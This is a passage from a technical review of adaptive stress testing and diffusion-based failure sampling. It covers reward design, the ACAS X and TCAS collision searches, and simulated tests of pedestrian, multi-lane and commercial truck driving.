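Koren and colleagues found more likely collisions this way than with tree search, and with fewer simulator steps. Part of the reason is that a network can learn to leave irrelevant disturbances near zero, whereas seeds always produce some noise. Their runs lasted up to 100 steps, with six disturbances per pedestrian at each step, so a full run with one pedestrian had 600 disturbances. A normal disturbance drawn at random lowers the log density by 0.5 on average, compared with its peak, so 600 of them lower it by about 300 even if none affects the crash.

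A trained network can also work for more than one encounter, whereas tree search must restart whenever the starting positions change. Lipkis and Agogino train the network from many starting positions so it learns a general rule for steering a simulation towards failure. They also give a reward at every step for each reduction in the distance to failure. Over a run, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final one, so they have much the same effect as a miss penalty but give guidance sooner.

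However, the network needs access to the state. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a ship's collision avoidance system in a simulator built from sealed components, which exposed only part of the state. To compensate, they used a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. They also list two other solvers that researchers have used with AST: Go-Explore, which returns to promising states and explores from there, and the backward algorithm, which starts training near the end of a known failure and works back.

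Some of these studies change the objective with little comment. Koren and colleagues' crosswalk study replaces the log density with −log(1 + *M*), where *M* is the Mahalanobis distance. For a single normal disturbance, *M* is the number of standard deviations from the mean. In the barrier example, (1, 1, 1) scores −2.08 and (3, 0, 0) scores −1.39, which reverses the correct order. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) uses −*M*, which gives both paths a score of −3. Only −*M*²/2 preserves the order, because the log density of a normal distribution falls by *M*²/2 from its peak. A search with either substitute still finds collisions, but they may not be the most likely ones.

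The discount factor has a similar effect. Lee and colleagues count every step's reward in full. The crosswalk study multiplies rewards by a further 0.99 at each step, a common way to stabilise training, so the penalty for a disturbance at step 100 is only about 37 percent of what it would be at the start. This favours collisions in which the unlikely events come late.

### Searching two systems at once

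Developers who replace one version of a system with another want to know where the new version fails and the old one did not. Lee and colleagues' differential form of AST searches for these cases directly. Developers could instead run AST on the new version and replay each failure on the old one, but both versions may fail in most of those encounters.

It runs two simulators side by side, identical except that one contains the system under test and the other the baseline. Both receive the same seed at every step. As long as the two systems issue the same advisories, the aircraft in both simulators fly identically. Once the advisories differ, the states diverge, and the same seed may produce different disturbances. The search treats the pair as a single simulator, so the tree search needs no changes. Its total reward adds up the following:

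| | System under test | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Run ends in a failure | +*R*<sub>E</sub> | −*R*<sub>E</sub> |
| Run ends without a failure | −*d*₁ | +*d*₂ |
| Each step before the end | log *p*₁ | log *p*₂ |

If one simulation ends first, it adds no more reward while the other finishes. The highest total rewards should go to encounters in which the system under test lets the aircraft meet but the baseline keeps them well apart.

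*R*<sub>E</sub> has to be large here too, for an additional reason. The reward includes *d*₂, the separation in feet in the baseline simulation, even when the system under test does not fail. Suppose the aircraft miss by 300 feet with the system under test and by 1,500 feet with the baseline. Leaving likelihood aside, the reward is 1,500 − 300 = 1,200. An encounter with an NMAC with the system under test and a 400-foot miss with the baseline earns *R*<sub>E</sub> + 400, so it ranks higher only if *R*<sub>E</sub> is above 800.

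The likelihood terms are also harder to interpret than in ordinary AST. Until the two runs diverge, *p*₁ and *p*₂ refer to the same disturbance, so the sum counts it twice. The total still penalises unlikely encounters, but it is not the log likelihood of any single encounter.

### Learning a distribution of failures

AST returns the best path it finds, or a short list. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, set a different goal: to generate failures in the proportions in which they would occur. Their target is the disturbance model restricted to failures:

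*p*\*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) if the run with disturbances *x* ends in failure, and 0 otherwise.

Here *x* stands for all the disturbances in a run. In the barrier example, the target covers every set of three errors that adds up to 3 or more, including (1, 1, 1) and (2.1, 0.2, 0.9).

Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) uses the kind of neural network found in image generators. In training, the program adds random noise to a path in many small steps until only noise is left, and the network learns to reverse each step. To generate a path, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to reverse the steps. The network also receives a robustness value, a number that falls as a run comes closer to failure, such as the smallest distance between two vehicles. After training, the tester can request paths with a given robustness.

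At first there may be no failures to train on, so DiFS approaches them in rounds:

1. The program draws paths from the disturbance model, simulates them and records the robustness of each. It sets a threshold so that a chosen fraction of the runs, say 30 percent, falls below it, and trains the network on all of them.
2. It asks the network for new paths, with requested robustness values spread evenly between the threshold and the failure level.
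3. It simulates these paths and records the robustness they actually have, which may differ from the request.
4. It computes a new threshold from the new runs in the same way, but never sets it beyond the failure level.
5. It adds the new runs to the old ones and retrains the network on those that met the previous threshold.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the threshold reaches the failure level.

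In the barrier example, the first threshold would be about 2.1 metres, because 30 percent of random runs end within that distance of the barrier. Delecki and colleagues simulated 10,000 paths per round. That many random runs of the barrier example would include about 400 collisions, so DiFS would be unnecessary. If collisions occurred once in a million runs, the first round would probably contain none, and later rounds would have to use smaller thresholds to reach them.

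DiFS uses the disturbance model only in the first round. After that, the network trains increasingly on paths it generated itself, and no step compares their likelihood with *p*(*x*). If the network starts to overproduce one kind of failure, nothing in the procedure corrects it. Delecki and colleagues tested for this by comparing its output with 1,000 true failures from direct Monte Carlo, and the match was generally good. But for the rarest failure they studied, collecting those 1,000 took two billion simulations. Testers who need DiFS most cannot run this check, because it requires enough direct simulations to make DiFS largely unnecessary.

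### Finding the same failure again

AST tends to return many versions of one failure. Suppose the car in the example also has a ditch on its other side and falls in if the errors add up to −3.1 or less. The most likely path into the ditch has a log density of −4.36, which makes it about 90 percent as likely as the best path into the barrier. But (1.1, 1, 0.9), a trivial variation on the barrier collision, has a higher log density of −4.27, and countless similar paths also rank above the ditch. A list of the best hundred paths could therefore consist entirely of barrier collisions. Lipkis and Agogino argue that this follows from the objective, whichever search algorithm is used, and that with enough training the top results will all be slight variations on the optimum.

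The simplest response is to search from many starting positions, as Lee and colleagues did with 100 encounters. Lipkis and Agogino object that this amounts to randomly sampling the starting positions, and that no search uses the results of the others.

Corso and colleagues instead changed the reward, giving each new failure a bonus proportional to its average distance from the best failures found so far. To measure the distance between two tracks, they divide each into the same number of segments and average the distances between the centres of corresponding segments. Dividing each track into ten segments, for example, lets them compare a track of 40 points with one of 60. With the ordinary reward, all 25 failures they collected were of a single type, in which a pedestrian walks into a stopped car, but with the bonus they found three types.

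With the bonus, the search no longer looks only for likely failures, so the tester must decide how much likelihood to give up for variety. The bonus also measures where the vehicles went rather than why they crashed, so two collisions with the same cause count as different if they happen on different parts of the road. A braking fault and a sensor fault that produce the same paths count as the same failure. Corso and colleagues also tried a reward that favours collisions for which the car was responsible.

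DiFS addresses the problem more directly, since finding varied failures is part of its goal. In a test on an F-16 autopilot designed to avoid hitting the ground, 98 percent of the true failures had a DiFS sample nearby, compared with 0.2 percent for AST.

### Dependence on the disturbance model

The most likely failure is only as realistic as the probabilities used to calculate it. If the third error in the barrier example had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the most likely collision would change from (1, 1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5, 2), and the chance of a collision would rise from 4.2 to 11 percent. In the crosswalk study, Koren and colleagues assumed that a pedestrian on average keeps the same walking speed and direction, and left a more realistic model to future work.

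Warner and colleagues treat the disturbance model as a specification for the sensors, so they don't need to measure real ones. In their tests of the truck planner, the standard deviation of the error in the other vehicle's lengthwise position is 1 metre plus 2 percent of the distance, or 2 metres at 50 metres. They argue that if a sensor's errors are no larger than those in the model, the truck should be at least as safe as the simulations indicate.

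The argument holds only if the size of the errors is all that matters. Their model draws a new error at every step, while a badly aligned radar would report the same error throughout. If one error applied at all three steps of the barrier example, the car would crash whenever that error was at least 1 metre. This would happen in 16 percent of runs, compared with 4.2 percent when each step has its own error. Even a sensor with errors 30 percent smaller would cause a collision in nearly 8 percent of runs if its errors persisted. A limit on the size of errors therefore has to come with a limit on how long they last. Lipkis and Agogino raise the same concern about sampling in general, warning that a model that omits a slight correlation between steps can make a real failure impossible to find.

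### Densities that are not probabilities

Lee and colleagues report a probability density for each NMAC they describe. One density is 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which they call an unnormalised measure of how likely the encounter is. Readers could easily take such a small number to mean that the encounter will never happen, a mistake Lipkis and Agogino warn about.

The number is small mainly because it is a product of many factors. Suppose the barrier example had 50 steps instead of three, and the barrier were moved back to 12.2 metres to keep the chance of a collision at 4.2 percent. The most likely collision would then have a density of about 2.5 × 10⁻²¹.

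Density also depends on which variable the tester uses to describe the disturbance. For example, suppose a pilot's reaction time has a median of 5 seconds, and its logarithm follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. Density is highest at 3.9 seconds if the tester uses the time in seconds, but at 5 seconds if the tester uses its logarithm. AST could therefore return different collisions for the same pilot behavior.

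In their general account of the method, Koren and colleagues say that the most likely failure provides a bound, since every other failure is at most as likely. This is true of individual failure paths if the search has found the most likely one, but it doesn't limit their combined probability. To estimate the combined probability, Lipkis and Agogino draw further runs around each failure that AST finds and weight them by how likely they are, a form of importance sampling.

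### Paths of unequal length

A run stops at the collision, so some paths have more disturbances than others. The probability densities of paths with different lengths cannot be compared fairly, because each extra step multiplies the total density by a number that depends on the units used to measure the disturbance. Actual probabilities do not have this problem. For example, the chance of two heads in a row is 1/4 whatever the later tosses bring, and it can be compared fairly with the 1/8 chance of a particular sequence of three tosses.

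Suppose the car's simulation stops as soon as the errors add up to 3. The two-step collision (1.5, 1.5) has a log density of −4.09, higher than the −4.26 of (1, 1, 1). If the tester records the errors in tens of metres instead of metres, each step adds 2.30 to the log density. The two-step path then scores 0.52 and the three-step path 2.65, so the order reverses even though the car and its errors have not changed.

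These positive scores also contradict the original 2015 paper, in which Lee and colleagues state that no term of the reward can be above zero. That is correct for the logarithm of a probability, but a probability density can exceed 1, which makes its logarithm positive. When disturbances have a small spread in the chosen units, each step with little disturbance earns a positive reward, so delaying the collision increases the total. When the spread is large, every step earns a negative reward, and the search favours early crashes.

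To estimate a probability from several failures, Lipkis and Agogino pad the shorter paths with random disturbances until all paths have the same number of steps. For ranking individual paths, it is simpler to pad with the most likely disturbance, which is zero in the example. The two-step collision then becomes (1.5, 1.5, 0), with a log density of −5.01 in metres, and (1, 1, 1) ranks first whichever unit is used.

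## Search experiments on aircraft collision avoidance

Lee and colleagues ran their tree search on prototypes of ACAS Xa while the FAA was still developing the system. They did not test the final version, so their results do not describe the system that airlines can now install.

### Two aircraft

For the two-aircraft tests, Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting positions from MIT Lincoln Laboratory's encounter model, favouring realistic positions that were likely to lead to a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Both aircraft carried the same prototype. The sensors were noiseless, and the pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, which was five seconds at first and three seconds after that. The search varied how each aircraft turned, climbed and changed speed until its pilot responded. It could still vary the turns and speed afterwards, because ACAS Xa only gives instructions about vertical speed.

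The search made 2,000 attempts from each starting position and returned the best path. In 18 of the 100 encounters, that path ended in an NMAC. For the other 82, the result does not show whether an NMAC was impossible from that starting position or the search missed one.

The 18 percent is the share of encounters in which the search found an NMAC. It does not estimate the probability of failure, because each NMAC is the best of 2,000 attempts that the search steered towards failure. When Lee and colleagues gave the tree search more computing time on a laptop, it found NMACs in more of the encounters, while direct Monte Carlo found none in the same computing time.

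Direct Monte Carlo finds NMACs when testers can run millions of simulations and draw a new starting position for each. In one set of nearly six million simulated encounters, a later prototype had an NMAC probability of about 1.7 in 10,000, which implies roughly a thousand NMACs. The tree search is useful because it can find a failure from one given starting position in a few thousand runs.

### Crossing in altitude before the pilot responds

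Several of the 18 NMACs happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to the first advisory. In the example Lee and colleagues describe, ACAS Xa instructs aircraft 1 to climb. Before its pilot responds, the two aircraft cross in altitude, so aircraft 1 begins its climb from below the other. ACAS Xa then reverses the advisory, but the pilot needs another three seconds to respond, and the NMAC occurs 36 seconds into the encounter.

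The table shows this sequence with round numbers chosen for illustration. Aircraft 1 starts 100 feet above aircraft 2 and is descending at 30 feet per second (1,800 feet per minute). Aircraft 2 flies level throughout. The pilot of aircraft 1 responds to each advisory with an acceleration of a quarter of *g*, about 8 feet per second squared.

| Time after the first advisory | Event | Vertical speed of aircraft 1 | Height relative to aircraft 2 |
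|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | ACAS Xa issues "climb" | −30 ft/s | +100 ft |
| 3.3 s | The aircraft cross in altitude | −30 ft/s | 0 ft |
| 5 s | The pilot starts to pull up | −30 ft/s | −50 ft |
| 8 s | ACAS Xa reverses to "descend" | −6 ft/s | −104 ft |
| 11 s | The pilot starts to obey the reversal | +18 ft/s | −86 ft |
| 13 s | Closest approach | +2 ft/s | −66 ft |

If the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally at 13 seconds, the encounter is a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Without the reversal, aircraft 1 would have been 39 feet below aircraft 2, so the reversal was right but too late. If the pilot had ignored both advisories and kept descending, the aircraft would have passed 290 feet apart. If the pilot had responded to the first advisory within two seconds, aircraft 1 would have passed about 125 feet above aircraft 2, with no need for a reversal.

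The failure therefore depends on the length of the pilot's delay. Lee and colleagues fixed that delay, so the search could change only the timing of the aircraft's manoeuvres relative to it. In their example, aircraft 1 changed its vertical speed twice before the advisory, and the aircraft were turning towards each other, which left less time. Both factors contributed to the NMAC. Lee and colleagues found that few of the NMACs had a single cause.

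### Which failures count as rare

Lee and colleagues judged several of the failures to be very rare in actual operations. In one, an aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate of 3 degrees per second while the other descended fast, a combination they considered very unlikely. The two aircraft met almost head-on after 48 seconds. ACAS Xa has to estimate an intruder's movements from its distance, direction and altitude, and a sharp turn quickly makes the system overestimate the time left before the aircraft meet.

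In other encounters the pilot first flew the opposite way to the advisory, because during the five-second reaction delay the simulated pilot carries on with whatever the search has chosen. This may be a steep dive after an instruction to climb. Lee and colleagues discount these cases because pilots do not normally fly like that, and they add that ACAS Xa resolved most of them. Real crews do sometimes act against an advisory, though for other reasons. Katz and colleagues cite the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, where one crew followed a controller's instruction that conflicted with their TCAS advisory. The search could not produce that kind of failure because its pilots always complied after the delay.

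The search also found encounters in which two aircraft were about to pass each other in level flight at different altitudes when one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other, leaving too little time for any advisory to take effect. Lee and colleagues think such manoeuvres are even rarer than their encounter model implies. In service, ACAS X issues a traffic alert to warn the crew about nearby aircraft well before any instruction to manoeuvre, but their simulator left out the effect of that alert.

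These are reasonable judgements about how pilots fly, but Lee and colleagues do not support them with counts from recorded flights. If the encounter model does overstate how often pilots manoeuvre suddenly, the error would also affect any NMAC probability estimated with it.

### Three aircraft

For encounters with three aircraft, Lee and colleagues spaced the aircraft evenly around a circle, all flying towards its centre. Without intervention, they would meet after about 40 seconds. The search made 1,000 attempts per encounter and found an NMAC in 25 of 100 encounters.

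The find rates of 18 percent for two aircraft and 25 percent for three do not establish that a third aircraft raises the risk, because the searches were set up differently. The two-aircraft search had twice as many attempts and took its starting positions from a model fitted to radar data. The three-aircraft search drew speeds and altitudes evenly from a fixed range and always aimed the aircraft at the same point. Even under equal conditions, a difference of seven encounters in a hundred could easily be due to chance.

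The most informative three-aircraft failure came from the way the systems coordinate. ACAS X and TCAS do this in pairs. As Katz and colleagues explain, the aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses its direction first and sends the other a message, either "do not climb" or "do not descend". With two aircraft, this ensures that one goes up and the other down. With three aircraft there are three pairs, and their decisions can form a loop:

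| Pair | Passes above | Passes below |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B |
| B and C | B | C |
| C and A | C | A |

Each aircraft now has to pass above one aircraft and below another, which is impossible because A would have to be above B, B above C, and C above A. The three pairwise decisions can combine in eight ways. Six of these put the aircraft in a consistent order, in which only the middle one receives conflicting messages. It stays level while the others climb and descend around it. The other two combinations are loops, in which every aircraft receives conflicting messages.

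In the NMAC that Lee and colleagues describe, the three aircraft begin by converging on the centre of the circle. When ACAS Xa issues its advisories, all three aircraft receive conflicting messages, and each pilot gets a "multithreat" advisory with the same vertical speed. The pilots obey, but the aircraft keep closing horizontally without gaining vertical separation, and the NMAC occurs after 38 seconds.

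The developers of ACAS X told Lee and colleagues that they already knew of this problem. Lee and colleagues call it very rare but important, and report that the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on it. The search rediscovered a known fault without any information about how coordination works, which is good evidence that the method can find design faults. The case also shows that stricter pilot training would not prevent every failure, because the pilots' compliance led to this NMAC.

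In another three-aircraft encounter, the middle aircraft had one aircraft below it and another closing from above. With several intruders, ACAS X evaluates each possible advisory against each intruder separately, then chooses the advisory whose worst outcome is least bad. When both directions are about equally dangerous, this rule gives little reason to prefer either. The encounter ended in an NMAC after 39 seconds, and Lee and colleagues were unsure whether any advisory could have resolved it.

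### Where ACAS X fails and TCAS does not

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues introduced the differential search in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, using it to compare ACAS X with TCAS. Lee and colleagues' journal study reports the full results for a later ACAS Xa prototype, version 0.10.3, and TCAS version 7.1. They searched 2,700 starting positions in each direction, made 3,000 attempts from each, and kept the ten best paths.

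| | NMAC with ACAS X, none with TCAS | NMAC with TCAS, none with ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Paths kept | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Paths ending in an NMAC | 28 | 39 |
| Starting positions of those paths | 10 | 22 |

In one of the ACAS X failures, two aircraft approached each other with vertical speeds of more than 70 feet per second, one climbing and the other descending. ACAS X instructed both to level off. During the five-second delay, each aircraft covered another 350 feet vertically. Levelling off at a quarter of *g* takes nearly nine more seconds and about 300 more feet. To level off without crossing, the aircraft would have needed about 1,300 feet of vertical separation when ACAS X issued the advisory. They crossed, and ACAS X then strengthened the advisory in the same direction, which brought them back together. TCAS issued no advisory in this encounter, and the aircraft passed safely.

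In two other examples, TCAS resolved the conflict by alerting earlier. One involved an aircraft turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. In the other, both aircraft tightened their turns towards each other after 25 seconds, and nine seconds before the NMAC, ACAS X instructed them to cross in altitude. After a five-second delay, the pilots had four seconds left, enough for each aircraft to move about 60 feet. Lee and colleagues question whether aircraft could reach the starting position of this encounter in real flight.

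ACAS X deliberately alerts late because waiting avoids many unnecessary alarms. These failures show that the delay is dangerous mainly when aircraft are climbing or descending fast, or when a turn suddenly shortens the time available.

In the TCAS failures that Lee and colleagues describe, the system more often advised an unsuitable direction and then reversed it late. In one, two aircraft approached nearly head-on at the same altitude. One changed its vertical speed after 17 seconds, and TCAS issued its first advisories just as the aircraft crossed. Obeying these advisories brought them closer together. TCAS reversed the advisories, but the aircraft crossed a second time before the pilots could respond. When the pilots obeyed the reversal, the aircraft crossed a third time, resulting in an NMAC 40 seconds into the encounter. ACAS X advised the aircraft to cross slightly earlier and did not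 change that advice.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the difference may come partly from how each system estimates an intruder's vertical speed. Both systems have to work it out from altitude reports rounded to the nearest 25 feet, because neither can measure it directly. An aircraft descending at 10 feet per second may report the same altitude for two or three seconds and then appear to drop 25 feet at once. ACAS X smooths out these jumps with a more sophisticated filter, which has less error and delay. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require a test that swaps the filters and leaves the rest of the logic unchanged.

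In another TCAS failure, two aircraft crossed horizontally, TCAS cleared its advisories, and the aircraft then turned back into each other's path. TCAS issued new advisories too late. ACAS X avoided this NMAC by instructing one aircraft not to descend as the two crossed.

### What the comparison shows

The differential search found 39 percent more NMAC paths for TCAS than for ACAS X. Lee and colleagues call this reassuring because studies using direct Monte Carlo also found ACAS X safer. The results agree in direction, which gives some support to the conclusion that ACAS X is safer, but the 39 percent is not an estimate of the difference in risk.

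The paths are not independent, because up to ten of them can come from one starting position and may be nearly identical. The number of starting positions is a better comparison, and ACAS X does even better on it, with 10 against 22. These numbers are small, though, and if both systems were equally easy to make fail, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in twenty.

A larger sample would not solve the main problem, which is that the counts depend on how well the search works against each system. One system's failures may be easier to find without being more common in flight. The search also excludes encounters in which both systems fail, even though these add to the risk of each. The results do show that ACAS X is not safer than TCAS in every encounter. An average improvement can hide these exceptions, which the developers could examine individually.

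Lee and colleagues confirmed by inspection that all 28 ACAS X paths were rare in practice. The calculated densities alone would not have shown this. Lee and colleagues judged all three of the examples they describe to be very rare, though their densities range from 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. The encounter with the fast climbing turn has the highest density of the three.

### Small drones

Lipkis and colleagues later searched for failures in a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, and presented the work in January 2022. They replaced the tree search with a neural network trained by proximal policy optimization, and found that the network performed significantly better. They also varied the drones' flight characteristics and coordination, and found the search very effective at producing near mid-air collisions within the 50-by-15-foot limits.

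Lipkis and Agogino reported a further test in slides dated May 2023. The drones were simple multirotors, and the network controlled their turns, vertical speed and forward acceleration. The drones began to comply with each advisory after one second, either turning at 3 degrees per second or accelerating vertically at a quarter to a third of *g*. The network could accelerate them at up to half of *g*, so a drone could manoeuvre into danger more sharply than it could follow an advisory.

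The trained network achieved a "failure elicitation rate" of 97 percent. This is also a find rate, since it measures how often runs ended in a failure when the network chose the disturbances. A find rate can be much higher than the probability of failure, as a simple example in the workshop paper by Lipkis and Agogino shows. A simulated aircraft approaches a runway in gusty wind, and a trained network chooses gusts that push it to one side or the other until it misses the runway. With ordinary random gusts, it would miss about four times in ten trillion landings.

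The 97 percent figure shows that the network can reliably find a way to defeat the prototype under the test conditions. Judging how serious this is would require knowing how far the network had to depart from normal flying, which the slides don't quantify. They include one example, labelled a "freeze failure", but its caption gives a closest approach of 183 feet horizontally and about 2.5 feet vertically. That is well outside the 50-foot limit stated on the preceding slide, and Lipkis and Agogino don't explain the discrepancy.

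In October 2023, NASA completed helicopter flight tests of ACAS Xr, a more recent version of ACAS X. *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith, 2024) describes the tests. According to the aviation magazine Aerospace America, helicopter crews flew scripted encounters from many directions, including head-on, from the side and from above. A search, unlike a script, adjusts the manoeuvres according to how the collision avoidance system responds.

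### How a finding can change the design

Developers change ACAS X mainly by adjusting the costs from which they compute its table. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes 15 months of tuning in which the developers produced nine versions of the logic. They computed a table for each version, simulated it alongside TCAS, listed where it performed worse, and changed the costs that seemed responsible. By comparison, TCAS version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes.

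The first version reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it issued ten reversals within 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The developers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. The final version issued about two-thirds fewer reversals than TCAS. However, a system with such a limit cannot reverse a second time if the other aircraft makes another unexpected manoeuvre.

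Early versions of ACAS X also issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall but more disruptive alerts, which tell a pilot to leave the current altitude. The developers added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. By the ninth version, ACAS X issued 28 percent fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS. Advisories that later had to be strengthened rose by 6 percent because ACAS X now gave a mild instruction first.

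Holland and colleagues also examined hundreds of encounters individually. When they saw undesirable behaviour, they described it in general terms so that a program could count how often it occurred across the set. A failure found by stress testing could inform the design in the same way. But the tuning they describe came before the first published search, in 2015, so it was not a response to the searches.

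Removing a rare failure can require many extra alerts. ACAS X could prevent some of the NMACs caused by a sudden dive towards a passing aircraft if it intervened before the dive, but it would then also have to intervene in ordinary passes, which look the same until the dive begins. Lee and colleagues cite simulations of 175,184 encounters in which two aircraft flew level, exactly 500 feet apart vertically. The ACAS X prototype issued 9,919 corrective alerts, which require the pilot to change vertical speed. Intervening in every encounter would add more than 165,000. Holland and colleagues report that visual separation of 500 feet between aircraft already accounted for 51 percent of the TCAS alerts recorded around busy US airports.

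To decide whether the change is worth more frequent alerts, a designer needs to know how many NMACs it would prevent. The search can't provide this number because it shows only that the failure is possible. Lee and colleagues concluded that, because such sudden manoeuvres are extremely rare, the trade-off has to account for the more common encounters. This trade-off does not apply to the loop of conflicting messages between three aircraft, because the developers could look for a better coordination rule without making ACAS X alert more often.

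### Acceptance and standards

Lee and colleagues say that the findings they reported to the developers contributed to the safety case on which RTCA accepted ACAS X in 2018, but they identify no change to the logic that resulted from a search. The three-aircraft failure is the closest to an example, but the developers already knew of it. The published evidence therefore supports only the more modest claim that the searches were one of several tools the FAA used to check the system.

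Standards for other versions followed. Committee minutes from RTCA (2021) record the final steps towards approving a standard for ACAS Xu, the version for larger drones. RTCA planned to publish the standard as DO-386, and EUROCAE, the European body that writes avionics standards, was to publish the same text as ED-275.

In 2025, Katz and colleagues described both TCAS and ACAS X as accepted international standards. They expect TCAS to remain in service long after ACAS X is introduced, so aircraft with different systems will meet for many years. The two systems coordinate using the same messages but may differ in when they alert and whether they issue a crossing advisory. Lee and colleagues searched only encounters in which every aircraft carried the same system, so they could not have found failures that arise only between TCAS and ACAS X.

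## Search experiments on automated driving

The first researchers to search for road collisions in simulation tested driving programs far simpler than ACAS X. The first published results from adaptive stress testing (AST) on a commercial planner came in 2026. The planner had no collisions in 2,000 random runs but collided in most of the runs that the search controlled.

### A pedestrian at a crosswalk

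In their 2018 study, Koren and colleagues tested a version of the Intelligent Driver Model that treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle ahead, so the car stops at the crosswalk. The car approaches at 25 miles per hour and ignores anyone who has not yet stepped off the kerb. The search controlled the pedestrians' movements and the car's sensor errors.

Koren and colleagues compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning in three encounters. In the table, a reward closer to zero means a more likely collision, as measured by their proxy for likelihood.

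| Encounter | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Reward without sensor noise | Deep learning: simulator steps | Deep learning: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the centre of the car's lane | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the centre | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, from opposite sides | 1,610 million | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

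The neural network found the likelier collision in all three encounters, even when Koren and colleagues recalculated the tree search's rewards without sensor noise.

The gain in speed is less certain. Koren and colleagues state that the network needed less than 1 percent of the tree search's steps, but in the second encounter it needed 43 percent. They also multiplied the tree search's average by 100, to represent the repeated runs needed for confidence in the result, but report doing nothing similar for the network. A single tree search reached a collision in the second encounter after about 18,500 steps, compared with 800,000 for the network. In the other two encounters, a single tree search took about 6 and 16 times as many steps as the network. The tree search's steps were also counted only up to the first collision, while the network's were counted through training until the results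 settled.

The second encounter exposed a fault in the driver model. The pedestrian starts further back, so the car ignores them until they enter the road. If the lane is 3.7 metres wide and the car 1.8 metres wide, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second then reaches the car's path in about 0.7 seconds. The car travels 7.6 metres in that time and would need almost 9 metres to stop, even if it braked immediately at 7 m/s². Koren and colleagues suggested that the car watch for pedestrians beyond the kerb. They had never intended the driver model to be safe, and this weakness was obvious from its design. The result therefore shows that the search works, but not that it can find subtle faults. They blamed the pedestrians for the other two collisions, and those collisions did not show how to improve the car.

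### Learned sensor errors and more lanes

Koren and colleagues assumed the size of the sensor errors, whereas Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, a project sponsored by the insurer Allstate, proposed learning it from data. Their method runs the simulation many times, compares the positions reported by the perception software with the true ones, and fits a probability distribution to the differences. The search then varies a few position errors instead of every pixel in a camera image. This makes the search much smaller but limits it to errors that the fitted distribution can represent. The driving programs were still simple: two equations for traffic flow and a controller that plans its path by optimisation.

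In *A novel framework for adaptive stress testing of autonomous vehicles*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2024) objected that most earlier AST studies of driving tested vehicles that could only speed up or slow down in a single lane. Their driving model can also change lanes and accounts for the vehicles behind it. They surrounded it with several vehicles on a multi-lane road and used California accident reports to calibrate the search. The search earns more reward when a collision with the vehicle under test becomes more probable, and also when the surrounding vehicles drive safely.

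Trinh and colleagues report finding failures with more complex manoeuvres than the existing AST method found. Requiring the other vehicles to drive safely should exclude crude attacks, such as a car swerving into its target. However, the main reward terms they list do not include the likelihood of the path, which the crosswalk study did include, so the search may find crashes that look plausible but may not be the most probable.

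### A commercial truck planner

In July 2026, Warner and colleagues from Stanford University and the automated truck developer Torc Robotics applied both AST and diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) to a commercial planner. The planner generates long candidate paths, selects one using a ranked set of rules, and refines it by numerical optimisation for safety and comfort. It also has safety overrides and separate modes for departure, highway driving and arrival. The search treated the planner as a black box and exchanged messages with it through Object Sim, a commercial driving simulator.

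In the test scenario, a car cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway. At each step, the search could only add a lengthwise and a sideways error to the car's position as the truck perceived it. It could not make the car drive more aggressively, and it added no errors to the car's perceived speed or heading. The standard deviation of the sideways error is 0.2 metres plus 0.6 percent of the sideways distance. For a car 20 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the side, the standard deviations are 1.4 metres lengthwise and 0.22 metres sideways.

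Warner and colleagues treat this distribution as an upper bound on sensor error rather than a measurement, so one test can apply to any sensor that meets the requirement. But AST does not draw its errors from the distribution. It can choose a large error at every step, though this lowers its reward. A sensor that meets the requirement might produce such a sequence less than once over the combined lifetimes of all trucks on the road. A collision found by AST is therefore possible under the disturbance model, but it does not show that compliant sensors would cause collisions at any noticeable rate.

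### What the two searches found

Warner and colleagues trained both searches and then evaluated them on fresh runs.

| Method | Training runs | Evaluation runs | Runs ending in a collision | Mean log density | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Monte Carlo | None | 2,000 | 0% | None | None |
| AST | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

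The searches did much better than direct Monte Carlo, even with training included. Training and evaluation together took about 14 and a half hours for AST and 17 hours for DiFS, compared with 26 hours for direct Monte Carlo. AST also needed tuning beforehand. Warner and colleagues tried 15 settings with 300 runs each, which added 4,500 runs, though developers might not have to repeat all of them for the next version of the planner.

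The planner had no collisions in 2,000 random runs, but its collision rate could still be as high as about one in 670. The result does show that failures are harder to find in the planner than in the driver models in earlier AST studies. Random runs were enough to find failures of the Intelligent Driver Model in the same study.

The two find rates, 94.6 and 3.1 percent, are for the same planner in the same scenario. They differ by a factor of 30 only because the methods choose errors differently.

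### How likely the truck's collisions were

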